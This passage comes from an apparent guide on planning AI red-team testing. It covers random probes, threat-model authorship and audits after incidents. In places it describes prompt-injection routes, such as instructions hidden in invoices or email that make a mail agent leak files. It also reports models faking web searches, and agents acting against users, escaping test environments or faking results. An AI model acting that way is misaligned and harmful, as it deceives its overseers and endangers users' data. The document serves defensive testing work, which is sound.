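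Finally, the reserve needs protection from urgent work, because a launch date will nearly always seem more pressing than a randomly selected probe of a calendar assistant. The team can require approval from someone outside the team for any other use of the reserve, carry unused days over to the next round, and report how many of the planned probes it completed.

### Drawing from what is running

A team could instead draw at random from the low-ranked rows of its threat model. That would test its scores, but it would miss any threat that nobody had thought to list.

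A tool inventory lists the tools, permissions and data connections each agent has, so it doesn't depend on anyone having imagined an attack. Suppose the mail assistant's threat model dates from March and the assistant gained access to a shared drive in June. The drive is in the inventory, so a tester who draws the mail assistant and asks what harm it could do will come across the drive. The tester needs to ask that open question because, if she works through the threat model's rows instead, she will probably overlook the same threats as the planner.

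Deployment logs record what agents read and did for real users. They might include sessions in which customers forward suppliers' invoices to the mail assistant and ask whether to pay them. A planner who thinks of the assistant as a calendar tool would have no reason to list payment fraud as a risk. The tester can take such a session, plant an instruction in one of the invoices and see what the agent does. Replaying the session unchanged would mostly test ordinary use, since few users have mail that contains an attack.

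If the team samples sessions directly from logs, a configuration that handles half of all sessions would take up about half the sample. The team can avoid this by picking a configuration first and then one of its sessions. A new tool has no logs yet, so the team still needs the inventory. If the rules of engagement forbid testers to send email to the agent, selecting email at random as a test target won't help.

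### What 20 probes can find

Without groups, the chance that 20 random draws miss all six severe configurations is

(140 × 139 × 138 × 137 × 136 × 135) / (160 × 159 × 158 × 157 × 156 × 155) ≈ 0.44

so the chance of drawing at least one is about 56%. Drawing a severe configuration is not the same as finding its flaw, however. If a one-day probe detects a severe flaw only half the time, the chance of finding at least one falls to 32%.

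If all 20 probes come back clean and probes never miss a flaw, up to 20 of the 160 configurations could still be severe at 95% confidence. A clean result would have a 5.7% chance with 20 severe configurations and a 4.9% chance with 21. If a probe finds a real flaw only half the time, the limit rises to about 43. A clean sample therefore doesn't show that the ranking worked. The team found 14 severe configurations above the cutoff, so if another 20 remained below it, the coverage gap would be 20/34, or 59%.

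If perfect probes find one severe configuration, the best estimate is 1/20 × 160 = 8, with an upper limit of 32. The estimated gap is then 8/22, or 36%. This is close to the true 30%, partly by luck.

The team can check how reliable its probes are by using ten of the 14 severe configurations it found in the in-depth tests. Testers who haven't seen those results would spend a day on each. If they find five of the ten flaws, a probe catches roughly half of severe flaws, and the team should double its estimate of the number missed. The check takes two tester-weeks, and it may overstate the probes' reliability because flaws below the cutoff could be harder to find.

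The team could instead spend the four weeks testing ranks 41 to 44 in depth. In the normal model with a correlation of 0.7, each of these has about a 16% chance of being severe, so the team would find about 0.6 severe configurations on average. Twenty one-day probes would find an average of 0.75 if they caught every severe flaw and about 0.4 if they caught half. To match the in-depth tests, the probes would have to catch about 84% of severe flaws, which is a lot to expect from a day's work on each.

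The comparison changes with the quality of the ranking. The last three columns show the expected number of severe finds:

| Correlation between score and true severity | Severe among the 160 | Ranks 41–44 in depth | 20 perfect probes | 20 half-reliable probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.62 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

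At a correlation of 0.5, half-reliable probes find as many severe configurations as the in-depth tests, and if the ranking is worse, the probes find more. But the team doesn't know its ranking's correlation and can't learn it by testing ranks 41 to 44, because those four are more likely to be severe than the rest of the 160 untested configurations. Only the random draw measures how many severe configurations the ranking missed. At a correlation of 0.7, a team that applied the 16% severity rate of ranks 41 to 44 to all 160 would estimate about 25 severe configurations instead of six.

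At a correlation of 0.7 and with half-reliable probes, that measurement results in about 0.25 fewer severe finds per round. The objection that random testing has a low yield is right in this case, but it is weaker for a team that has never checked its ranking, because that team can't rule out being in the first row of the table.

### Random tax audits

The IRS faces a similar problem. It chooses most of the returns it audits because they seem likely to be wrong, but its National Research Program audits a stratified random sample, drawn separately from groups such as income bands. The agency uses these random audits to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to train the system that scores returns for other audits.

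Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, used these random audits to test different ways of choosing which tax returns to audit. They could do this because examiners had checked the returns almost line by line, so the outcome was on record even for returns that a scoring system would have skipped. Their simulations used data from 2006 to 2014 and chose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000.

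Always choosing the returns with the highest predicted yield recovered $43.6 million, compared with $12.7 million for purely random selection. Random audits also fell on honest taxpayers more often, with 53% leading to little or no change in tax, compared with 37% of targeted audits. But a model trained on the targeted audits estimated average unpaid tax across all returns with a bias of 16.4%. Making a tenth of the selections random reduced the bias to 6.1% and still recovered $41.3 million.

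Estimating from the random tenth alone avoids this bias in principle. But that tenth was only about 60 audits a year, and its estimates had a standard deviation of 37% of the true figure. When all 600 audits were random, it was 15%. A small reserve can therefore improve a ranking's estimates but still be too small to give a precise estimate by itself.

Henderson and colleagues also designed a method that gives every return some chance of selection, with higher chances for returns with higher predicted yields, and then weights the results. One version recovered $40.5 million with a bias of 0.6% and a standard deviation of 24.5%. A red team could likewise draw configurations with odds that rise with their scores, but it would need a minimum chance for the lowest-scored ones, as the researchers provide for their groups of returns. If a configuration has a one-in-100 chance of being probed, a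 single severe finding there counts as 100 severe configurations, which makes the estimate very unstable.

These results probably make targeted selection look better than it would be for most red teams. Every method in the simulation began with two years of random audits, so the scoring model first learned from representative data, which most red teams don't have. On the other hand, a system under test can gain new tools during the year, while a tax return can't, and 600 audits a year is far more than 20 probes.

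Even careful audits miss a lot. *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes a statistical adjustment the IRS uses for errors its examiners didn't detect. The adjustment raises the estimate of tax lost each year to underreporting by individuals from $145 billion to $278 billion, so by the IRS's own figures, the audits found only about half the missing money. GAO criticised the IRS for not investigating why. It is therefore not especially pessimistic to assume that a one-day probe of an AI agent catches half of all severe flaws.

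The programme's history also shows why a reserve needs protection. According to Laffie's *National Research Program*, an earlier random-audit programme ended amid cost overruns and complaints that it was intrusive. GAO's *Tax Administration* reported that by 2003 the last detailed study of compliance dated from the late 1980s, so the IRS had out-of-date information. The agency restarted random selection with about 47,000 returns from tax year 2001.

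The new sample later shrank too, from about 14,200 returns for tax year 2015 to 3,400 for 2016, according to GAO's 2024 report. The IRS described the cut as a temporary measure to save money, and officials now expect to sample 4,000 returns a year. Before the cut, the sample included more than 2,500 people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit. It now includes fewer than 500, which makes it harder to estimate errors for that group.

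### Random tests of software

Software researchers argued for years about whether random tests are worth running, usually comparing them with partition testing, in which a tester divides the possible inputs into groups and tries at least one from each. Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, reported simulations suggesting that random testing may often be more cost-effective.

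*Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) checked this result under a wider range of assumptions. In the original model, it took 32 random tests to equal 25 partition tests, so random testing would be the better choice if each random test cost at least a fifth less. Across the variations tried on that model, random testing was at least 80% as likely as partition testing to find a failure. Partition testing gained a larger advantage when the groups with the most failures were ones that random inputs seldom reached. *On comparisons of random, partition, and proportional partition testing* (Ntafos, 2001) confirms that the early studies found no significant advantage for partition testing.

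These results don't count against severity rankings. Hamlet and Taylor concluded that dividing up the inputs helps if the tester already suspects where the failures are, and a severity ranking is a list of such suspicions. They proposed "suspicion testing", which concentrates on code by inexperienced programmers, code with a history of failure and code that makes its designers uneasy.

They objected to treating a clean result from targeted tests as proof of reliability. To be 99% confident that a program fails less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about 4.6 million successful tests drawn from typical use. One successful test in each of 100 groups gives high confidence only that the failure rate is below about one in 25. Weyuker and Jeng, who analysed the same comparison in 1991, noted that groups whose members all behave alike are extremely unusual. A red team should therefore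 be cautious about clearing five similar mail assistants after testing only one.

The debate concerns programs that receive ordinary inputs, whereas an attacker will search for the one input in a million that works. A red team should therefore choose its targets at random but attack each one deliberately.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has been building evaluations from its users' conversations since at least 2025. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes a method that draws past ChatGPT conversations at random, cuts each one off after a user's message and has an unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders then look for 20 known kinds of misbehaviour, and a separate audit looks for new ones. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

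The audit found a problem nobody had listed, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. GPT-5.1 had learned to use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues say their method would have exposed this before release, but they ran the test afterwards. The finding is also a single example of a fairly common behaviour, so it is limited evidence that random selection finds unlisted threats.

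Random conversations also gave better forecasts than difficult ones. OpenAI's usual safety tests include prompts that made earlier models misbehave, and its GPT-5.4 documentation cautions that error rates on these prompts don't represent average traffic. For misbehaviours whose frequency changed by at least half between releases, the random sample correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, while the difficult prompts did so in seven.

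Across all 20 categories, the forecasts did no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. The worst forecast was 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues mostly blame differences between their replay system and the real product. Even a representative random sample can therefore give a bad estimate if the test conditions differ from real use.

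The sample also left out much of the traffic that matters for indirect prompt injection. It excluded conversations with file attachments, for technical reasons, along with traffic from business accounts and from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Hidden instructions often arrive in files, and business accounts are likely to hold the data that attackers most want. OpenAI couldn't have found a flaw that needs an attachment, no matter how many conversations it sampled.

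Replay is harder for agents because an agent acting on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, using roughly 120,000 coding sessions from OpenAI's staff. When the imitating model had access to the original session, the code and similar material, a model asked to spot the real session chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing. Without any of that material, it chose the imitation 11.6% of the time. This suggests that companies could replay their own agents' logs safely.

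Outsiders have less data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the forecasting exercise with public conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were reasonable for ordinary chat, but the errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour related to agents' work.

OpenAI also searches its logs less randomly, by looking for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse. It reports that these are roughly twice as likely to contain violations of its rules for model behaviour. This is an efficient way to find problems that annoy people, but it would probably miss a successful data theft, because a user who doesn't notice the theft has no reason to become upset.

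### How large the reserve should be

No published evidence establishes the right reserve for agents. The four weeks in the example are 9% of a 44-week budget, and the simulated tax audits got useful results from 10%, but neither figure is a rule. The IRS uses a much smaller share. Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race* reports roughly 626,000 individual audits closed in fiscal year 2022, so a random sample of 4,000 is about 0.6%. Such a small share can be enough because what a sample can reveal depends much more on the number of audits or probes than on their share of the budget.

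For the 160 untested configurations and perfect probes, the figures are:

| One-day probes | Tester-weeks | Chance of drawing at least one of six severe | Most that could be severe if all are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 33% | 40 |
| 20 | 4 | 56% | 20 |
| 40 | 8 | 83% | 10 |
| 80 | 16 | 99% | 4 |

A team can choose a row by deciding what result would make it change its ranking. For example, a team might decide to rebuild its ranking if it learned that more than ten severe configurations were untested. It would then need about 40 clean probes to rule that out, and more if the probes are unreliable. It could spread the probes over two rounds if the agents don't change much between them.

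Twenty probes are enough to detect a useless ranking, but not to tell a good ranking from a mediocre one. If the scores carried no information, 16 of the 160 configurations would be severe, and 20 perfect probes would have only an 11% chance of missing them all. That chance would be 44% if six configurations were severe and 76% if two were.

For a team with no earlier random results, 20 probes are a sensible start. A severe find justifies a larger reserve in the next round, especially if the threat was missing from the threat model. Weak agreement between two people who score the same configurations also justifies one, as does a batch of new tools added since the last scoring. A team can also compare severe finds per tester-week, which in the example are about 0.17 for ranks 37 to 40 and about 0.09 for half-reliable random probes. If the random probes did as well as the last in-depth tests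 over several rounds, the scores near the cutoff would add nothing, and the team should move more weeks into the reserve.

If several rounds of random probes find no problems, the team could justify a smaller reserve, provided it has checked its probes against known flaws. A year without reported problems wouldn't justify a reduction if the team ran no probes during that time.

### Rare disasters and long attack chains

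Random sampling is a poor way to look for a single catastrophic flaw. If only one of the 160 configurations could ruin the company, 20 random probes have a one-in-eight chance of including it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in replaying conversations, where a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. Hamlet and Taylor criticized partition testing but considered it the only way to test for catastrophic failures, because a tester can design cases to target them.

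So the reserve can't replace the ranking. A configuration that could cause irreversible harm should get an in-depth test even if the team thinks the harm is very unlikely. The team can give groups with more dangerous tools a higher chance of selection in the draw, then correct the estimate with weights. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar correction for rare failures in conversations. This approach works only if the team puts the dangerous configurations in the right group, which again depends on judgement.

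Short probes also miss long attack chains. EchoLeak required an attacker to get past several safeguards in one email, and a tester with one day might give up at the first. If a day is never enough to find a certain kind of chain, a thousand clean probes are no evidence that such chains don't exist, and the calculation with half-reliable probes is far too optimistic for chains of that kind.

Using the reserve for four random in-depth tests instead would solve this problem, but four draws have only a 14% chance of including one of the six severe configurations. A better compromise is to pick two of the 20 probes at random before the work starts and extend each to a full week, which adds eight days. Over several rounds, comparing the testers' findings from the first day with their findings by the end of the week would show how much the short probes miss.

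Some chains run through more than one agent, as when a mail assistant writes a note that a payments agent later reads. If the team's list only has a row for each agent, a tester could probe both and find nothing wrong with either. The list also needs a row for the connected system when agents pass content to each other.

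## Changing who writes the threat model

A random draw changes which configurations a team tests, but somebody still has to decide what could go wrong with them. If the same person writes the threat model every year, her training and habits determine which threats it lists. Suppose the person who writes the mail assistant's threat model spent ten years defending company networks. She will probably list stolen passwords and malicious attachments, but she may never think of an employee asking the assistant for a colleague's salary. If she found a severe flaw in the payments agent last year, she is likely to score payment threats highly again, because she can easily picture the attack that worked.

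A second author might list threats that the first overlooks. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) describes a military precedent. Before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israeli analysts reportedly agreed that Arab troop movements were no threat. Israeli intelligence later set up a unit called Ipcha Mistabra ("the opposite side") to challenge prevailing assumptions.

### Four ways to involve another author

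A company can replace the threat model's author on a schedule, ask a second author to list threats before seeing the existing list, hire an outside team, or open the product to public testing.

| Arrangement | Main cost | Error it can correct | Error it may leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled replacement | Time for each newcomer to learn the product | Scores nobody has questioned for years | Threats the newcomer also overlooks |
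| Second author | Hours to write another list and compare the two | One author's omissions and odd scores | Assumptions the whole company shares |
| Outside team | Fees, secure access and briefings | Shared assumptions, including a badly chosen scope | Threats that depend on product details |
| Public testing | Rewards, and staff to read every report | Ignorance of attacks that outsiders know | Threats outside the targets on offer |

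The company learns least from replacing the threat model's author. If the new author's list of threats differs from one written a year earlier, nobody can tell whether the old author was wrong, because the product may have changed. A new author who starts from last year's list may also copy most of it. If two authors instead work separately from the same documents, any differences between their lists come from their judgement.

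An outside team is worth the extra money mainly when the company suspects that its own rules of engagement are flawed, since employees tend to take those rules for granted. Public testing resembles the competitions described earlier, where participants found new ways to carry out threats the organisers had already chosen.

### How much one list leaves out

Microsoft's STRIDE method gives people writing threat models a checklist of six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (falsely denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An analyst draws how data moves through a system, then considers which kinds apply to each part. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 master's students in 14 teams apply the method to a newspaper's digital publishing system, then compared each team's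 list with the threats from STRIDE's catalogue that applied to the system.

In the first two years of the study, ten teams missed an average of 64% of these threats. In the third year, four teams analysed a version with login and access controls and missed 69%. The participants were students, but they had more training than the two hours most practitioners at Microsoft reportedly received.

Among the first ten teams, those that spent longer didn't find more threats. Scandariato and colleagues also looked for recurring omissions in the two categories with the most missed threats and found none, which is encouraging for anyone combining teams' lists. If two teams each missed 64% of threats and their omissions were unrelated, 41% (0.64²) would be missing from both lists. The real figure would probably be higher, because some threats are harder for everybody to spot.

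The teams also differed widely. One found 53 threats and missed two, while another found eight and missed 52. A company whose author was as thorough as the best team would gain little from a second list, but it might not know its author was that thorough. The students generally seemed unaware of how much they had missed. The study could count only threats in the catalogue, so it provides little evidence of how often authors miss new ones.

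*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) reports a smaller comparison in industry. One team used STRIDE and found 12 correct threats, while the other used a variant called eSTRIDE and found 13. The STRIDE team found four high-priority threats, all of which were among the eight that the eSTRIDE team found. Merging the lists would therefore have doubled the STRIDE team's high-priority threats and added none to the eSTRIDE team's. A company would benefit from the merge mainly because it couldn't know beforehand which team would do better.

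Fifteen of the STRIDE team's 27 entries contained too little information for the researchers to judge whether they were correct. Someone who merges two lists will have the same trouble with an entry that only says "data theft", so each author should explain in a sentence how the attack would work.

Changing the threat-modeling method seems less promising than changing who writes the model. Scandariato and colleagues cite an experiment with 63 students in which attack trees may have produced more threats than misuse cases. Attack trees break an attacker's goal into steps, while misuse cases describe how someone could abuse each function. But two other experiments, with 75 and 33 students, compared misuse cases with different alternatives and found no significant difference in the number of threats.

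### Writing and merging a second list

The second author should have experience with similar products but should not have worked on the existing ranking. A manager gives her the product documents the original author used, including the tool inventory, permissions and data connections, but not the old threat model, its scores or past findings. The manager should also withhold the rules of engagement until she has finished, because otherwise she may leave out a serious threat that those rules wrongly exclude.

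A second author writes down each threat, how the attack would work, and her scores for likelihood and impact. She saves her list with a date before anyone shows her the first list. A third person then matches the entries and merges the lists, keeping every threat that appears on either one, with each author's scores next to it. If only one author listed a threat, the team treats it as having the lowest rank on the other list.

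The team then tests a few of the threats whose ranks differ most. Before testing, each author writes a sentence explaining her score, so that the result can correct a specific belief, such as "no outsider would bother to send this email". The team can also use the overlap between the two lists to estimate how many threats are missing from both. But it can't use the tests of disputed threats to estimate the coverage gap, because it didn't choose those threats at random.

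Writing a second list for every configuration would take too long. The first ten STRIDE teams spent an average of 25 person-hours on one system, about half of it writing up the threats. At that rate, 200 configurations would take 5,000 hours, or 125 forty-hour weeks, about three times the testing budget in the running example. With one-sentence descriptions, the second author might need only 12 or 13 hours per configuration and could cover ten in about three weeks. The team could choose ten that represent different designs and check whether any new threats also apply to similar products.

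### Why averaging hides a lone high score

Suppose two authors score five threats to a mail assistant that can read a shared drive. Each score is likelihood times impact, and the team has time to test two of the threats.

| Threat | Original author | Second author | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant sends a reply to the wrong person | 15 | 12 | 13.5 |
| User gets the assistant to write harmful text | 12 | 9 | 10.5 |
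| Assistant deletes mail it should keep | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Hidden instructions make it leak shared files | 3 | 15 | 9 |
| Hidden instructions add calendar entries | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |

The file leak ranks first on the second author's list and last on the original author's. A team that averages the scores ranks it fourth, so it tests the misdirected reply and the harmful text and never learns which author was right about the leak. If the original author had not listed the leak and the team counted that as 0, the average would be 7.5 and the leak would still rank fourth. Adding authors can make the problem worse, since four scores of 3 and one of 15 would average 5.4.

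Averaging scores does help when authors disagree because of random error. In the earlier example, each of two people's scores could correlate with true severity at no more than about 0.71. If their errors are independent, the average of their scores could correlate at up to about 0.82. In the normal model, that lowers the minimum share of severe configurations missed from about 30% to about 19%.

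When two authors score a threat very differently, one may know something the other doesn't, and averaging their scores discards that information. A sensible compromise is to average the scores where the authors roughly agree and test the threats where they don't. Always taking the higher score would let one alarmist author fill every place above the cutoff.

### Newcomers in bug bounties and factory audits

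Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public bug-bounty programmes, which pay outside researchers for the flaws they report. Programmes with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many rewarded bugs. Within one programme, researchers soon stopped finding bugs, and a tenth find was roughly 70 times rarer than a first. Across all the programmes together, it was only about 11 times rarer, so researchers who had stopped finding bugs in one programme often still found them in others.

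Maillart and colleagues therefore advise programmes to prioritise recruiting new people over keeping even those who have done well. They also describe researchers as complements rather than substitutes, which supports adding an author more than replacing one.

The data don't compare newcomers with veterans working on the same product at the same time, though. Some researchers probably left for newly launched programmes because those still had easy bugs, not because they had run out of ideas. A popular product could also attract more researchers and have more bugs for unrelated reasons.

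Factory inspections offer a more direct test of whether it matters that an inspector is new to a site. In *Monitoring global supply chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of factories' compliance with their customers' codes of conduct. When a member of the audit team had audited the factory before, the team reported 4% fewer violations, or about 6.2 instead of 6.5. It is unlikely that repeat auditors simply went to better factories, because the auditing firm assigned people mainly by language and availability, and the researchers adjusted for differences between factories and for the number of earlier audits.

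Sending a team that was new to the factory made only a small difference, about the same as two additional training courses for the team's best-trained member. Each course was associated with 0.14 more reported violations. Teams also reported more violations when their most experienced member had been in the job longer, although the gain shrank with each year. A company that replaces an experienced threat-model author with a beginner could therefore lose more than it gains. Moving experienced authors between products would give each product a new author without losing experience.

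Short and colleagues also found that auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent, rather than the customer, paid for the audit. Outside testers may have a similar reason to go easy on a product group that hires and pays them.

Checklists may be a cheaper alternative to changing people. Jin and Lee (2013), in *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance*, studied Florida restaurant inspectors who received a handheld device that reminded them of 1,000 possible violations. The device led them to detect 11% more violations. This increase is larger than the one for factories, but the two studies cover different kinds of inspection and different rules, so the comparison doesn't prove that checklists work better. The STRIDE students also had a checklist and still missed most of the threats, apparently because there were too many to work through. A checklist also can't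 remind people of threats that its writers never considered.

### Mixed results from rotating financial auditors

Since 1978, the United States has required the partners who lead audits of public companies to rotate, and since 2002 the limit has been five years. *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation* (Florio, 2024) covers 128 studies of rules that rotate audit partners or whole audit firms. Favourable and unfavourable results were roughly balanced until 2015, and favourable ones have been slightly more common since. Outcomes depend on the country, the method and whether the partner or the whole firm changes.

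American evidence gives little support to the idea that a new audit partner brings a useful fresh look. CPA Practice Advisor (2020) describes two studies that found no significant fall in reporting quality over a partner's five years and little or no improvement after a mandatory change. One found some evidence that quality declined under the new partner, perhaps because the change lost knowledge of the client. Results from China were more positive. ACCA (2018), a professional body for accountants, reports research suggesting that changing the partner can improve an audit without changing the firm.

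Rotation in accounting is also meant to keep partners independent of the managers they audit. A partner who works with the same managers for years may become reluctant to challenge them, and the Chinese researchers blamed such long relationships for weaker audits. Replacing a threat model's author does much less for independence, because the new author still works for the company that built the product. The main remaining benefit is a fresh look, and the American studies found little sign of it.

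One argument for auditor rotation does apply to threat models. According to Florio, supporters of rotation expect departing auditors to work harder in their final year because a successor will examine what they did. A threat-model author might likewise be more careful if she knows someone else will write a list to compare with hers.

### Keeping what the old author knew

The main objection to rotation is that a new author knows less about the product. In a 2003 study of compulsory rotation of audit firms, the US Government Accountability Office warned of "the loss of auditor knowledge that is not carried forward" (quoted in Lennox, *Auditor tenure and rotation*). A newcomer to the mail assistant might not know that a harmless-looking export tool can reach the payroll system, and would then score the tool too low.

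A company can reduce this loss by appointing a record-keeper who stays with the product when authors change. She logs tool changes, completed tests, past flaws and every decision to exclude a threat, but she doesn't score anything. While a new author is writing, she answers factual questions such as "Can this tool reach payroll?" but saves opinions such as "We looked at that and it's fine" until the list of threats is finished, because they could pass on the old author's blind spots.

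Research on auditing gives this arrangement some indirect support. Florio notes that changing the audit partner seems less harmful than changing the firm, because the rest of the audit team keeps its knowledge of the client. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, cites a study of Italy, where firm and partner rotation are both compulsory. It found that only changes of partner improved audit quality. Adding a second author to the threat model avoids most of the loss of knowledge that comes with replacing someone, because the original author stays and can correct factual mistakes after the two lists are merged.

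### Language models as extra authors

A language model can draft a threat list in minutes, so a team could ask several models and merge the results. This would help most if the models missed different threats, but there are reasons to doubt that they do. Models learn from much of the same public text, and the eight models that Feng and colleagues tested as severity raters mostly erred in the same direction. Repeated drafts from one model are also likely to overlap. In the SIRAJ experiments, a model repeated itself much more when it wasn't shown its earlier test cases.

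A team can use its own records to check how much two models' omissions overlap. Suppose it knows of 20 serious threats from past tests, and each model misses eight of them. If the omissions were unrelated, both models would miss about 20 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 3.2 of the same threats, and the merged list would contain about 17 of the 20. If they share seven omissions, the merged list contains only 13, one more than either model found alone. The team should use flaws that it never published, because the models may have read about public ones such as EchoLeak. It can run the same check on a model and a human author, since they may make a better pair than two models.

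Merged drafts can also become too long to use. Scandariato and colleagues calculated that if an analyst considered every part separately, the systems in the first two years of their study would have an average of 214 possible threats, a number they called "possibly unmanageable". Someone has to remove the entries that don't apply. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), a registered report, concerns this step, in which people judge whether a listed threat is valid. Even a good result wouldn't show that a language model can find the threats a human author missed.

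### Who belongs on an AI red team

Majumdar and colleagues want AI red teams to include policy experts, ethicists and specialists in the product's field alongside technical testers. They cite research that found most employees who do red teaming have limited proficiency in linguistic, cultural, legal or ethical matters. *Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) also criticises AI security practices for lacking diversity and participation. Both papers argue for broader teams, but neither measures whether such teams find more severe flaws. The factory data offer some evidence from another field, since audit teams with both men and women reported 7% more violations than all-male teams.

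The results on rotation come from bug bounties, factories and accounting, not AI red teams. A developer could run its own trial on 40 configurations that already have threat models. For 20 chosen at random, the original author would spend 12 hours looking for new threats. For the other 20, a second author would also spend 12 hours, writing a list without seeing the existing one. Testers who don't know which author proposed a threat would then try the three highest-scored new threats for each configuration. Without the first group, the developer couldn't tell whether extra finds came from a different person or from another 12 hours of work.

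## Auditing the ranking after an incident

Random probes and a second author can expose a mistaken ranking before anyone is harmed. Incidents expose some of the remaining mistakes, but a team that only fixes the flaw behind an incident won't learn why it never tested for that flaw. In an audit of the ranking, the team looks for the reason, then for other threats that the same mistake has kept below the cutoff. No developer is known to have published such an audit for an agent product, so the procedure below is a proposal based on the causes of error described earlier.

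### From the old ranking to a new scoring rule

The auditor first recovers the ranking as it stood the day before the incident, including the scores, the reasons for them, the cutoff, the exclusions and each agent's tools. She needs a saved copy, because people may have changed the scores in a working spreadsheet since then. If there is no copy, she should record the old rank as unknown instead of asking people what they remember.

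Next she finds where the threat lay. Teams may word the same threat differently, so she searches by the attacker's route and by the result. She also checks other teams' lists and the rules of engagement. Then she classifies the fault:

| Fault | What the old records show | What needs correcting |
|---|---|---|
| Not listed | No row on any list, or an exclusion from scope | How the team builds its lists and sets its scope |
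| Scored wrongly | A low score that the facts at the time didn't support | The assumption behind the score |
| Outdated | A reasonable score for an earlier version of the agent | The events that trigger rescoring |
| Ranked correctly but not acted on | A high rank with no adequate test, fix or response | Who can stop a test or a release, and when |

An incident can involve several of these faults, or none. If a team correctly estimates that each of 100 threats has a 2% chance of causing an incident this year, it should expect about two incidents from them. So harm from a low-ranked threat doesn't prove that its score was wrong.

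After classifying the fault, the auditor rescores every threat that depends on the same assumption, and the team changes the rule that produced the score. Suppose that in March the mail assistant's team gave "hidden instructions in email" a likelihood of 1, because "no outsider would bother", and an impact of 1, because the assistant could only write to a calendar. In June the assistant gained access to a shared drive. In August an outsider's email made the assistant send out a confidential file. The impact score was reasonable in March but became outdated in June. The likelihood score was wrong from the start, since researchers had already published many such attacks and sending an email costs almost nothing.

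Raising this threat to 4 × 5 = 20 moves the mail assistant above the cutoff but leaves every other score the same. The auditor searches the saved ranking and finds "no outsider would bother" next to 11 other threats. Seven concern agents that never read anything from outsiders, so those scores can stand. The other four need new scores. The team then decides that nobody may give a likelihood below 3 to an attack through outside content just because attackers seem uninterested, and that an impact score expires when an agent gains a new data connection.

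The team should try the new rules on the whole saved ranking before adopting them. If the rules raise 90 configurations to the top score and the team can test only 40, they don't help the team choose which to test, and the team has probably overreacted to one incident.

### Reviews that don't wait for harm

Teams should also audit near misses, in which an attack or failure began but ended before it did serious harm. The auditor needs to know whether a safeguard or luck prevented the harm. If it was luck, she should treat the case as though the harm had happened. Teams should audit reports that triagers closed and later reopened too, such as the one about GitHub's Copilot Agent.

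METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants developers to track such incidents systematically, and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

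Some product changes should trigger a review even if nothing has gone wrong:

- a new tool, data connection or permission
- a new source of content that outsiders can write to
- the removal of an approval step, filter or sandbox, even for a test
- a new model, or training that makes the current one more persistent
- a connection that lets one agent read what another writes
- a new group of users with more sensitive data

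These reviews can be short, because the team only has to rescore the threats that the change affects.

### Scoring the old threat without knowing the outcome

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, gave people short accounts of events such as a 19th-century war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how the event had supposedly ended. Those people judged the ending more likely than people who were told no ending did, whether or not the ending was true. They were largely unaware of the effect, and when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, they still overestimated how likely they would have thought it.

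An auditor who knows that the mail assistant leaked a file will find a likelihood score of 1 absurd, even if it was reasonable in March. She will probably blame the score too often, and bad luck or a later product change too rarely.

To guard against this, the team can ask people who don't know about the incident to score the old threat mixed in with others. For example, five raters might score the threat and nine others that had similar scores in the March ranking, using the product documents from March. The team needs several raters because the CVSS studies found that one person may score the same flaw differently on another day.

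If the median likelihood score for the email threat is 3 and the decoys stay near their original scores, the March score was probably wrong on the evidence then available. If the raters give the threat a 1, as the original team did, the March score was defensible. If the scores for all ten threats rise by two points, the raters are harsher than the original team, and the scoring problem isn't specific to the threat that caused the incident.

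Rescoring works poorly for a famous incident because most qualified raters will recognise it. The team can ask raters afterwards whether any threat was familiar and set aside the scores of anyone who recognised the case. If the threat was never listed, there is nothing to rescore, but the team can give the March documents to new authors and see whether any of them lists it.

### The share of incidents from below the cutoff

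A team with enough incidents can estimate how often its ranking fails. If 5 of 12 incidents came from threats below the cutoff or missing from the list, the estimate is 42%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 72%. That interval is too wide to distinguish a good ranking from one barely better than chance. It also assumes that the incidents are independent, so the team should count several incidents caused by the same flaw as one.

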